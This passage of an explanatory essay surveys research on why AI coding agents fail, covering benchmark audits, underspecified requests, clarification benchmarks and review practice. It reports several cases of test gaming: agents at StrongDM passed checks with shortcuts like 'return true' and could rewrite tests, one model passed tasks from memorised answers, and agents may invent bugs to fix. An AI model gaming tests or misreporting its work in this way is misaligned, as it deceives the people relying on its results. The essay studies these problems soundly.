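The same work would also disappoint a requester who wanted all three changes but described only one. The 18.8% is therefore a better estimate of how often the description was at fault, at least among problems that were hard for o3. The SymPy developers knew about the other two issues, though, which were left out when the pull request was turned into a benchmark task.

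A model can also pass a flawed task by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task came from. An agent working on a company's private code couldn't fill in missing requirements this way. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

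That recommendation lasted until July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its repository to distinguish real gaps from those the surrounding code would resolve, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

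These figures include tasks whose tests check too little, a fault that can't explain failure because it lets incomplete work pass. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Subtracting those tasks leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, so by either count roughly a quarter of the tasks have a fault that could cause an agent to fail, such as overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. The subtraction is approximate because the engineers often found several faults in one task. The best model fails fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must pass some of the faulty ones, perhaps by guessing what the tests expect.

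### One description, two readings

Both those benchmarks took their tests from existing projects. DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch, with tests intended to accept any correct solution. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) still judged 29 of the 113 descriptions underspecified. They used AI agents to write extra tests for behaviour the official tests didn't cover. They counted a requirement as ambiguous if the description didn't state it, the reference solution met it, and most models that had passed the task did something else.

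In one task, the agent has to add a flag, `is_following_end`, to a log window that keeps the newest entry in view until the user scrolls away. The flag shows whether the window is following the end of the log, but the description doesn't say what its value should be when automatic scrolling is off and the window is at the end. The reference solution sets it to false because the window won't follow new entries, while all 30 attempts that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true because the window is at the end. Either choice makes sense, and one more sentence in the description would have settled it.

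In another task, a monitoring tool has to announce that a service has recovered after a set number of consecutive successful checks. When that number is two, the reference solution resets its counter before announcing the recovery and reports 0. All seven attempts reported 2. Again, the description didn't specify when to reset the counter.

None of these agents failed their task, because the official tests didn't check either point. The 29 in 113 is therefore a share of descriptions, not of failures. It may overstate the ambiguity, since a model can recognise an unstated requirement but skip it because no test checks for it, and several models can misread a clear description in the same way. But the rule misses any gap that most models happened to fill as the author intended.

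### What predicts success

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, looked for patterns across 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, rather than for faults in particular tasks as the auditors did. An agent running the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted each task about five times on average. It solved half of the tasks on every attempt and never solved about a third.

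The researchers measured 54 features of each task. Thirteen described the developers' own solution, including how many lines it deleted and how many separate places it changed. Fourteen described the repository, for example its number of files. The other 27 described the wording of the prompt, including its length, sentence structure and number of ambiguous pronouns. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict from these features whether the agent would solve the task at least once.

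The usual score for such a prediction is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen task the agent solved above a randomly chosen task it didn't. Random guesses score 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two solved tasks have predicted chances of success of 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsolved tasks have 0.7 and 0.2. The solved task ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

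| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Developers' solution | 0.846 |
| Repository and solution | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The task description's wording alone predicted success only slightly better than chance, and adding it to the other features barely improved the predictions. The most influential features were how many lines the solution deleted, how many separate edits it made and how far apart those edits were, with agents doing worse when the work was scattered.

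Wording mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. Among 575 tasks with a predicted chance of success close to the average, at least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction in 70.3% of cases, compared with 26.8% for the easiest tasks and 6.8% for the hardest. However, half of the 54 features describe wording, so a random ranking would put at least one of them in the top five about 97% of the time. In a typical medium-difficulty task, the strongest wording feature had only about 40% of the influence of the strongest other feature. Wording may decide the outcome when no other feature does, but the 70.3% figure does not measure how often that happens.

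The more serious limit is that Al-Haque and Johnson measured how people wrote their descriptions, not what they left out. "Let users upload photos" is short and has no ambiguous pronouns, so it would look easy to interpret. The walking club's finished issue would look harder because it is much longer and full of conditions. The study is good evidence that awkward sentences seldom decide whether an agent succeeds, but it can't show the same for missing requirements.

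The statistical model may attribute some of the effect of missing requirements to other features. A solution that changes twelve places probably involves more decisions than one that changes a single line, so more can be missing from its description. The statistical model would attribute any resulting failures to the size of the solution. Together, the features explained only about 41% of the variation in how often the agent passed each task. Some of the rest is luck, since the agent passed 17.7% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. The study also covers only one AI model working in one way, mostly on Python projects, and that model may have seen some of the code in training.

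### Adding the missing information

A better test is to add information to a description and see whether the agent then succeeds. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a study with contributors at IBM, does this for details such as the function name in the Pylint task, and calls the additions "hints". In one task from Ansible, a program for managing computers, the agent has to add a way of detecting language settings. The short hint gives the new function's name, the file it belongs in and the inputs it takes. The full hint is 13 times as long and also specifies which command to run and which settings to prefer.

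The researchers compared several ways of choosing which names to disclose in a hint on 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The narrowest selection included only new names that connect the solution to the tests, about 1.2 per task, while the broadest included 17.2. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna solved 58.8% of the tasks without a hint, 69.5% with the narrowest selection, and between 70.2% and 72.5% with the broader ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from very little information, but the hint had to include more than the names. On 68 tasks where the narrowest selection had something to disclose, Luna solved 38 without a hint, 37 with the names alone, and 50 when the hint also gave details such as the file and inputs.

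By a rough calculation from these results, missing details caused 26% of Luna's failures. Luna failed 54 of the 131 tasks without hints and 40 with the narrowest hints, so the hints removed 14 failures. For two weaker models, the same calculation gives about 10% (MiniMax M2.5, 12 of 123 failures) and 5% (DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6 of 120).

One likely reason for the difference is that weaker models fail more often in other ways. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and no agent can pass 15 of them from the description alone, a weak agent might fail those 15 and 45 others, so the descriptions would account for 25% of its failures. A stronger agent might fail the same 15 and only five others, which would raise the share to 75%. As agents improve, descriptions can therefore cause a larger share of failures even if requesters write them the same way. This may also explain part of the difference between OpenAI's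 audits and the work by Al-Haque and Johnson. OpenAI's first audit examined only the problems that o3 did not reliably solve, while Al-Haque and Johnson included every task their agent attempted.

The 26% figure is still fragile. Each model attempted each task only once, so a few lucky runs would change it noticeably. The researchers also chose tasks whose solutions introduced new names, and such tasks are more likely than most to need this kind of hint. On three other Python benchmarks, the narrowest hints changed Luna's total by at most one task. As in the Pylint example, many of the details matter only because a test checks for them.

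Fuller hints can have a much larger effect. On the 68 tasks, DeepSeek solved 10.3% without a hint, 29.4% with the interface details, and 72.1% when the hint also described what each piece of code should do. But another model wrote those descriptions after seeing the reference solution. Some of the improvement probably came from clearer requirements and some from being told the answer, and the experiment can't separate the two.

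*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) examines the 441 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that are bug reports. The researchers labelled the kinds of information in each report and ran an agent on it three times with each of three models. The agent was most likely to succeed when the report suggested a fix, even after the researchers allowed for the report's length, the task's estimated difficulty and the size of the developers' solution.

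They then took 65 bug reports that contained every kind of information they were studying, and removed one kind or a combination at a time. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, or the statement of what should have happened, made no significant difference. Removing the suggested fix made a significant difference, and removing both the fix and the location of the fault had the largest effect. Developers value reproduction steps, but an agent that can run the code may be able to work them out. A suggested fix is harder to replace, but finding the fix is part of the work the requester wanted the agent to do.

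The removals may look less harmful than they would be on private code, because a model that has memorized a fix can produce it without the explanation in the report. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions or descriptions from memory.

### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

Studies of real projects avoid the artificial marking, but they make causes harder to separate. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) examined 3,180 pull requests from GitHub's agent and the issues they came from. A language model scored each issue on 32 criteria. Projects merged the resulting pull request more often when the issue had a narrow scope (by 16.4 percentage points), contained all the information needed to act (16.7 points), covered expected and unusual behaviour (10.7 points) or avoided ambiguity (8.4 points).

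The difference was larger when the criteria were combined. Projects merged 77.1% of the pull requests from the 118 issues that scored well on every criterion positively associated with merging, and 45.9% of those from the 292 issues that scored poorly on all of them. If the descriptions caused the whole difference, better ones would have prevented about 58% of the failures in the second group, reducing the share not merged from 54.1% to 22.9%.

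The true figure is probably lower. A small, familiar task is easier to describe and easier to complete, so its description can score well without being the reason the agent succeeds. The scope criterion measures whether the work is small enough for one automated change, which depends largely on the task itself. Sayagh also tried to predict which pull requests projects would merge. In the best prediction model, the problem-definition scores alone had an AUC of only 0.583, and the acceptance and validation scores alone had 0.543. General facts, such as the length of the issue and the project's history of pull requests, reached 0.688.

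Several teams have instead read rejected pull requests one by one. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 from popular GitHub projects. Most commonly, in 38%, nobody had meaningfully reviewed the change. Another 23% duplicated work in another pull request, and 17% failed the project's automated checks. Maintainers didn't want the feature in 4%, the code was incorrect in 3%, and it was incomplete in 2%.

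The 1% recorded under "wrong task description" covers pull requests whose own description was almost empty or showed a misunderstanding of the task, so it can't be used to estimate how often requesters wrote poor specifications. A poor specification could also cause a failed check, an incomplete change or an unwanted feature, and the reviewer would record only the result.

Other studies classified similar pull requests differently. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests that had at least one human comment. It found clear evidence of agent failure in 35.7%, workflow causes such as duplication or inactivity in 31.2%, and no visible reason in 33.1%. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 unmerged bug fixes. Another pull request had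 already solved the problem in 22.1% of them, tests failed in 18.1%, and the fix was incorrect or incomplete in 15.3%. Technical causes, including these test failures and faulty fixes as well as build and deployment failures, accounted for about 39%.

Even if poor descriptions caused all of these technical failures, they would explain fewer than four in ten rejections in either sample, though they may also have caused some of the rejections with no stated reason. But the three teams all used the same collection of pull requests from 2025, so their results aren't independent, and they describe older agents. Studies also differ greatly in which causes they count as technical. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributed only 4.4% of 92 rejections to technical reasons, and found that changes in the project and the complexity of the pull requests were more common causes.

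Some of the recorded reasons for rejection do involve how someone prepared the task. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) includes cases where the agent couldn't reach necessary information, such as private data or code in another repository. Every pull request in its sample that reviewers rejected for its size came from an agent. A requester could have prevented some of these rejections by supplying the information or dividing the work. Checking whether someone else was already doing the work might have prevented duplicate pull requests, but a more detailed description wouldn't have.

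### A study that would settle it

For strong agents on benchmarks, the task description accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of failures, according to the most direct estimates. In 18.8% of o3's difficult problems, tests checked functions that the description didn't mention, and short hints removed 26% of Luna's failures. These figures measure different kinds of omission, and the omissions behind the second are largely names that a human reviewer might not care about. Sayagh's 58% is closer to an upper limit for badly described issues than an estimate for ordinary ones. The rejection studies can't be used to estimate a share, because nobody compared the rejected work with what the requester had wanted.

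*LHAW* (2026) measures how much agents' success falls when specific details are missing from a task description. It starts with tasks on which agents can make real progress when they have all the information, including some from SWE-Bench Pro. It then removes details that affect the outcome and runs the agents again. Because the task stays the same, a consistent fall in success must come from the missing details. But the researchers choose what to remove, so the results can't show how often real requesters leave out such details.

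A decisive study would begin with several hundred real requests for work on private code, exactly as people wrote them. Before any agent started, the researchers would interview each requester and write a complete version of the request that included all the requirements but no hints about the solution. Several agents would attempt each task several times from each version. Reviewers who didn't know which version an agent had received would accept any solution that met the complete requirements. To calculate the share of failures due to the description, the researchers would subtract the failure rate with the complete version from the failure rate with the original, then divide the result by the failure rate with the original.

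If complete descriptions cut failures from 40% to 30%, the study would need about 360 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving agents both versions of each task would reduce that number. The interviews would still miss requirements that the requesters hadn't discovered yet, so the study would measure only the effect of adding what they could have written down at the start.

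## Whether agents can find or ask for what is missing

Careful specification would matter less if an agent could recover what the requester left out. Whether it can depends on where the missing requirement is. The walking club's request to "let users upload photos" had gaps of three kinds:

- The committee knew that only the uploader should delete a photo but hadn't written it down. The agent needed to ask.
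- The site's code shows how large a route map can be. The agent needed to investigate.
- Nobody had thought about the order of photos in a report. Someone needed to decide.

Choosing wrongly between asking and searching the code wastes effort or does harm. If the agent asks the volunteer how large a route map can be, the volunteer has to look in the code, which the agent could have done faster. If the agent searches the code to learn who may delete photos, it may find that any signed-in member can replace a route map, and apply the same rule to photos.

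### Requirements an agent can find in the project

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents investigate well enough. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, came out in October 2026. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again".

Suppose a customer places a £40 order. The shop asks the payment company to charge the customer's card, and the company does, but the confirmation never reaches the shop, which sees only a timeout. The new module retries the payment, as the owner wanted, so the customer pays £80. A test that checks whether the module retries after a timeout will pass. But the shop's logs already show that payments that timed out had usually gone through. An agent that read the logs could make the module check for an earlier charge before retrying.

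Liu and colleagues use the example to define three terms. *Stated requirements* are those in the owner's instruction, such as retrying after a timeout. *True requirements* are everything the work must satisfy to succeed, including charging each order exactly once. *Inferred requirements* are the agent's working estimate of the true ones. The agent starts with only the stated requirements, but it can revise its estimate by reading files, running experiments or asking questions.

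Asking the owner wouldn't have helped much here. They were wrong about the cause, believing that the payments were failing, and based the instruction on that belief. They would probably have repeated the same belief when questioned.

TiGanEval has 64 tasks, 40 of them software tasks adapted from DeepSWE and 24 research tasks such as machine learning experiments. Each task has five true requirements, all of which an agent can discover from the code, the records or trial runs. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. A language model plays the owner and knows only what a real owner plausibly would. The agent can question the owner and submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the owner learns of one visible consequence, such as a customer paying twice, and writes a new message about it.

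For comparison, each model also attempted every task once with a complete instruction. The table shows how often the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, up to four submissions | Complete instruction, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
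| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

The partial instruction lowered these models' success rates on the first submission by 53 to 67 percentage points, and by 55 to 75 points on the software tasks alone. Meeting all five requirements is a strict standard, and the models often came close. Kimi-K3 met 68.8% of the individual requirements on its first submission but met all five in only 21.9% of tasks.

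Further submissions closed much of the gap for some models. In a real shop, though, the feedback after the first submission would be complaints from customers who had paid twice.

Liu and colleagues also varied the standing instructions. A model told to treat the owner's messages as evidence about the project met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on its first submission than the same model told to treat them as the complete specification. An ordinary requester would probably gain less from adding the first instruction, because the stricter prompt also forbade the model to infer requirements from documentation or failed experiments, and few people would write such a prohibition.

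Following this advice could also lead an agent to add features that nobody wanted. TiGanEval doesn't measure this risk, because its score depends only on the five requirements. A requester who invites an agent to look beyond the request still needs to say what is out of scope.

### Why agents miss what is in front of them

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from all twelve models they tested, including four small ones, and found that 72 failed mainly because the agent mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own. In 21, a trial run printed the violation and the agent never acted on it. In 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.

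Agents also tended to repair the fault the owner reported and miss the general rule. In one task, the owner reports that a program finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The full rule also requires the program to release the connection when reading fails or the program abandons it halfway. An agent that fixes and tests only the reported case will treat the work as finished. The eight frontier models failed to meet 40% of reported requirements within the next two submissions. They met 84% of those same requirements when the instruction spelled them out.

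The models differed in how many unstated requirements they found on their own. One task was to build a nightly check on whether servers still had their approved settings. The owner stated one of the five requirements, and the rest were in the project's documentation and recorded runs. Kimi-K3 found two of the unstated requirements before its first submission. GPT-5.6-Luna found none at first but learned from each complaint and met all five requirements on its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol met two of the five requirements throughout and twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

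Adding a separate planning stage didn't help. Kimi-K3's success rate on the first submission fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek's from 25.0% to 21.9%, while Luna's stayed at 3.1%. The agents often stopped investigating too early and wrote plans that covered only part of the task.

Other evidence suggests that agents understand the purpose of a task better than its technical details. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), three agents captured a task's intent and scope more reliably than other aspects of it. Claude Code captured only 54.2% of the expected points about code structure, and Codex captured 42.0%. Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, but 41.6% of those about constraints and how to check the result.

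### How often the answer is within reach

TiGanEval's tasks all contain gaps by design, so they can't show how common such gaps are. Liu and colleagues therefore also analysed 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. Users wrote an average of 17 messages per session. People read each session and judged whether the first instruction covered every requirement that later proved necessary. In 56% of sessions, it left out at least one.

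The readers then looked at the useful requirements that users had added later in those sessions and judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of them before the user mentioned them. The readers counted evidence that appeared during the work, such as an error message, so fewer may have been discoverable at the start. They also knew what the user would say next, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was.

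Even if the figure is right, nearly half of the useful additions had to come from the user. The analysis doesn't separate requirements the user had known all along from those worked out during the session.

### Getting agents to ask

When only the requester has the missing information, the agent has to notice the gap and ask. Older models rarely did so on their own. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Six models then worked from the original issue, from the short version alone, or from the short version with a simulated user who had the original and could answer questions.

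The models didn't ask questions unless the prompt told them to, so the researchers required them to ask. Asking then raised success by up to 74% relative to working from the shortened issues without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its success rate with the original issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. In a separate test, most of the models couldn't reliably tell a complete issue from a shortened one.

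*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide whether to ask about gaps in a task. It uses 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks, and people put three to five gaps in each. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The answers appear nowhere in the project, and an agent can't reasonably guess them. For instance, a missing retry count wouldn't qualify if the answer was three, because many programmers would pick three anyway.

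The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague answers if a question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The agent must resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69.1% when it had all the answers from the start and 9.4% when it had to ask for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.7% to 5.3%, and GPT-5.4 from 67.3% to 1.3%.

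A later model, GPT-5.5, did much better, passing 32% of the software tasks and finding 55% of the gaps. That still isn't enough for most tasks, since the agent has to find every gap in a task.

The agents also couldn't find most gaps from the request alone. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at the project will therefore miss many of the important ones. A requester can let the agent read the project first, without making changes, and then answer its questions.

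### Asking too much

An agent can also fail by asking needless questions. HiL-Bench's main score, Ask-F1, penalizes both errors. *Precision* is the share of questions that target a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. Ask-F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

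The software tasks had 3.55 gaps on average, and both models missed most of them. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.5 questions per task and found 23.5% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task and found 34.6%, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

A relevant question is worth asking if the likely harm from guessing outweighs the time it takes to answer. Suppose a wrong guess would take the volunteer an hour to fix, and answering a question takes five minutes. Asking saves time on average if the guess has more than a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong. Answering a question about the colour of the upload button would take longer than fixing a wrong guess, because the volunteer could change the colour in a minute. Whether to delete the original photos is worth asking even when the agent is almost sure of the answer, because nobody can restore them afterwards.

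If the agent asks a question at midnight and waits for the answer, the volunteer also loses a night's work. The agent can often continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, or make a provisional choice that is easy to reverse and list it for the volunteer.

It also helps to ask several questions at once. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how many exchanges agents need. They took 750 small programming problems and made three versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents, all instructed to seek clarification, then questioned a scripted user. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, averaging 1.5 exchanges per condition. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and averaged 2.4, partly because it asked about one thing, waited for the answer and only then found another gap.

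The average number of exchanges can be misleading because it counts only the conditions an agent recovered. Aider running GPT-5 averaged 1.6 exchanges but recovered only 39.6% of the conditions. HiL-Bench and ClarEval also reward different ways of asking questions, since a question that covers three gaps saves time in ClarEval, while HiL-Bench's simulated colleague resolves at most one gap per question.

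ClarEval also reports that GPT-4o solved 89.0% of problems with clear instructions but only 8.9% with ambiguous ones. Vague terms lowered performance the most. The drop is a poor guide to what happens in a real codebase, because each problem is a single function with no surrounding project to investigate, and a model has little to work from when the function's goal is missing.

### Learning which questions to ask

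An agent needs to ask questions the requester can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing selected kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 tasks. Information about the error itself seemed to matter most, although the results were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information firmly. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to an error). A user who reports a bug is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run.

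The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a separate coding agent. The training rewarded specific questions about useful information that the issue lacked and the user could provide.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
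| Complete issue from the start | 41.6% | none |

The test used 250 issues, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three tasks and could be luck. Its main advantage is asking 41% fewer questions for about the same result. The reported result is 88% of the agent's performance with complete issues, but the agent would have reached 54% of that level without asking anything. Asking questions recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 percentage points lost to missing information, or 75%.

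Questions can also do harm. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than without asking. They think the unanswerable questions cluttered the agent's context. Even with the full training, the original issues contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions and about the same share of GPT-5's.

Trinh and colleagues also improved a model's judgement through training. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The model became better at finding gaps and avoiding needless questions, and it passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though each test used only 30 tasks.

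*CONTRA* (2026) keeps a question only if different answers would lead to different code, rather than relying on the agent's own sense of whether to ask. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and balanced missed and needless questions better overall. By this rule, an agent would ask the walking club why it wants photos only if the reason would change what it built.

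### Getting an answer and using it

An agent can ask the right questions and still build software that doesn't meet the requirements. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 480 complete projects from short, vague requests and let them ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements but passed only 37.2% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered slightly fewer requirements (69.6%) and passed slightly more tests (38.2%).

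On a smaller set of 50 projects, the researchers put every available question and answer into the request at the start, so the agent no longer had to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than with a single coherent specification of the whole project. Scattered answers seem to be harder to build from. After a long exchange, a requester can have the agent rewrite the specification to include all the answers, then correct the result before coding starts.

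The best results with recent models come from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests understanding and coding separately. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further help. In a separate run, it answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67% of tasks. These figures don't show how well an agent asks on its own initiative, because the instructions required the agent to clarify important details.

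In the real conversations behind the tasks, clients disclosed some requirements only after their first request, on average 69% of them in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions can therefore uncover many of these requirements, but a requester who won't be available later should expect some to surface too late.

### Requirements nobody has decided

We can learn little from these tests about requirements that nobody has settled, because a benchmark needs a correct answer before the agent starts. HiL-Bench requires a single, definite resolution for every gap. In TiGanEval, the owner may not know a requirement, but the project already determines it. The order of the walking club's photos is still unsettled, because neither the club's code nor anything the committee has in mind determines it.

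An agent can still help by pointing out the choice and showing each option. For example, it might show the committee the same ten photos in upload order and in the order the walkers took them. Upload order is easy to change later, so the agent could also use it for now and mention it in the pull request.

More consequential choices need someone with the authority to make them. If the agent asks the volunteer whether visitors should be able to download full-size photos of members' children, the volunteer may type "yes" just to keep the work moving, even though the committee hasn't made that decision.

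### Simulated users and deliberate gaps

Real people are slow and expensive to recruit, so nearly all of these results rely on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a benchmark in which agents help a user by following company policy. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

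This kind of helpfulness should make agents look better at clarification than they are, but simulated users can also make agents look worse. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users led researchers to underestimate agents on hard retail tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones. Switching the model that played the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three existing sets of checks failed to detect a simulated user that favoured one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranking.

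The coding benchmarks reduce some of these problems by restricting what the simulated user can say. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of their simulated owner's messages five times each, and 96% of the new versions conveyed only what the owner had seen. Restrictions can also make the simulated user less helpful than a real colleague. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague rejects broad questions, but a real one might mention the missing rule when asked, "Is there anything else I should know about errors?"

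The gaps are also artificial. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues found that real incomplete issues contain more code, error messages and file names than the issues they had shortened, so an agent may have more to work with in practice. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so an agent that always assumes something is missing will always be right. That agent would bother users unnecessarily when their requests were already complete, as 44% of the first instructions in the SWE-chat sample were.

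### What would show that the gap is closing

Agents are getting better at asking for missing information. GPT-5.4 passed 1% of HiL-Bench's software tasks when it could ask questions, and GPT-5.5 passed 32%. There is no comparable trend yet for agents finding the information themselves, and TiGanEval's published results don't include any GPT-6 model.

A higher score with incomplete instructions wouldn't be enough to show that agents had become better at finding or asking for what is missing, because better programming raises scores with both incomplete and complete instructions. Suppose an older model succeeds on 10% of tasks with incomplete instructions and 65% with complete ones, while a new model succeeds on 35% and 90%. The new model is much more useful, but the missing requirements still lower its success rate by 55 percentage points, as they did for the older model.

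The gap would be closing if that difference shrank to, say, ten points on the first submission while success with complete instructions stayed high. The requests should be ones that people really wrote, with complete ones mixed in so that needless questions count against the agent. The people who wrote them should answer the agent's questions, and the researchers should record how long this takes, because an agent that needs 40 minutes of answers to save 30 minutes of writing hasn't reduced the requester's work.

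## Whether meeting the acceptance criteria is enough

Suppose the walking club's agent finishes the photo feature overnight, and the automated tests for criteria 1 to 7 all pass. The volunteer could spend an hour reading the diff, or could try the site with the secretary and merge the change without reading the diff. Skipping the diff would save busy teams a lot of time, but it makes sense only if work that meets the criteria is nearly always acceptable.

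### Checking evidence instead of code

Reading code is only one way to find out whether software works. For an exact rule such as the upload limit, a test is more reliable than a tired reviewer. Stern, at Agoda, wanted this kind of evidence to replace line-by-line inspection.

navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by a founder of the AI team at the security company StrongDM, describes what the evidence should look like. An agent's statement that it fixed something counts for nothing. Something must be true before the change and something else afterwards, with a record of both.

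| Kind of change | Before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | The steps that trigger the bug fail | The same steps work | Logs, traces or screenshots |
| Library update | The project uses a version with a known weakness | It uses a safe version | The changed list of versions and a successful build |
| Migration | The old pattern appears throughout the code | It appears nowhere | A code search with no results |
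| Security patch | A scanner reports the weakness | The scanner reports nothing | The scanner's report |

The pull request also includes the agent's plan and a note of anything still uncertain. With this information, a reviewer can ask whether the change does the right thing without having to work it out from the diff. The agent must also be allowed to change nothing, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and fix that.

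### A team that doesn't read its code

StrongDM's AI team goes further by forbidding people to write or review code in what the company calls its software factory. McCarthy (2026) sets out these rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

StrongDM's *The Principles* calls the starting point for the work a seed, which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. At StrongDM, people define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and what limits apply. Once the work is fully specified, agents write the code, run it, use the results to correct it, and repeat this until it passes a set of checks and keeps passing them.

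The team first used ordinary tests as those checks. The agents soon found shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent could also rewrite a test that was stored with the code. The team therefore switched to *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. For the walking club, a scenario might be that Asha adds five photos from her phone and then removes a blurred one.

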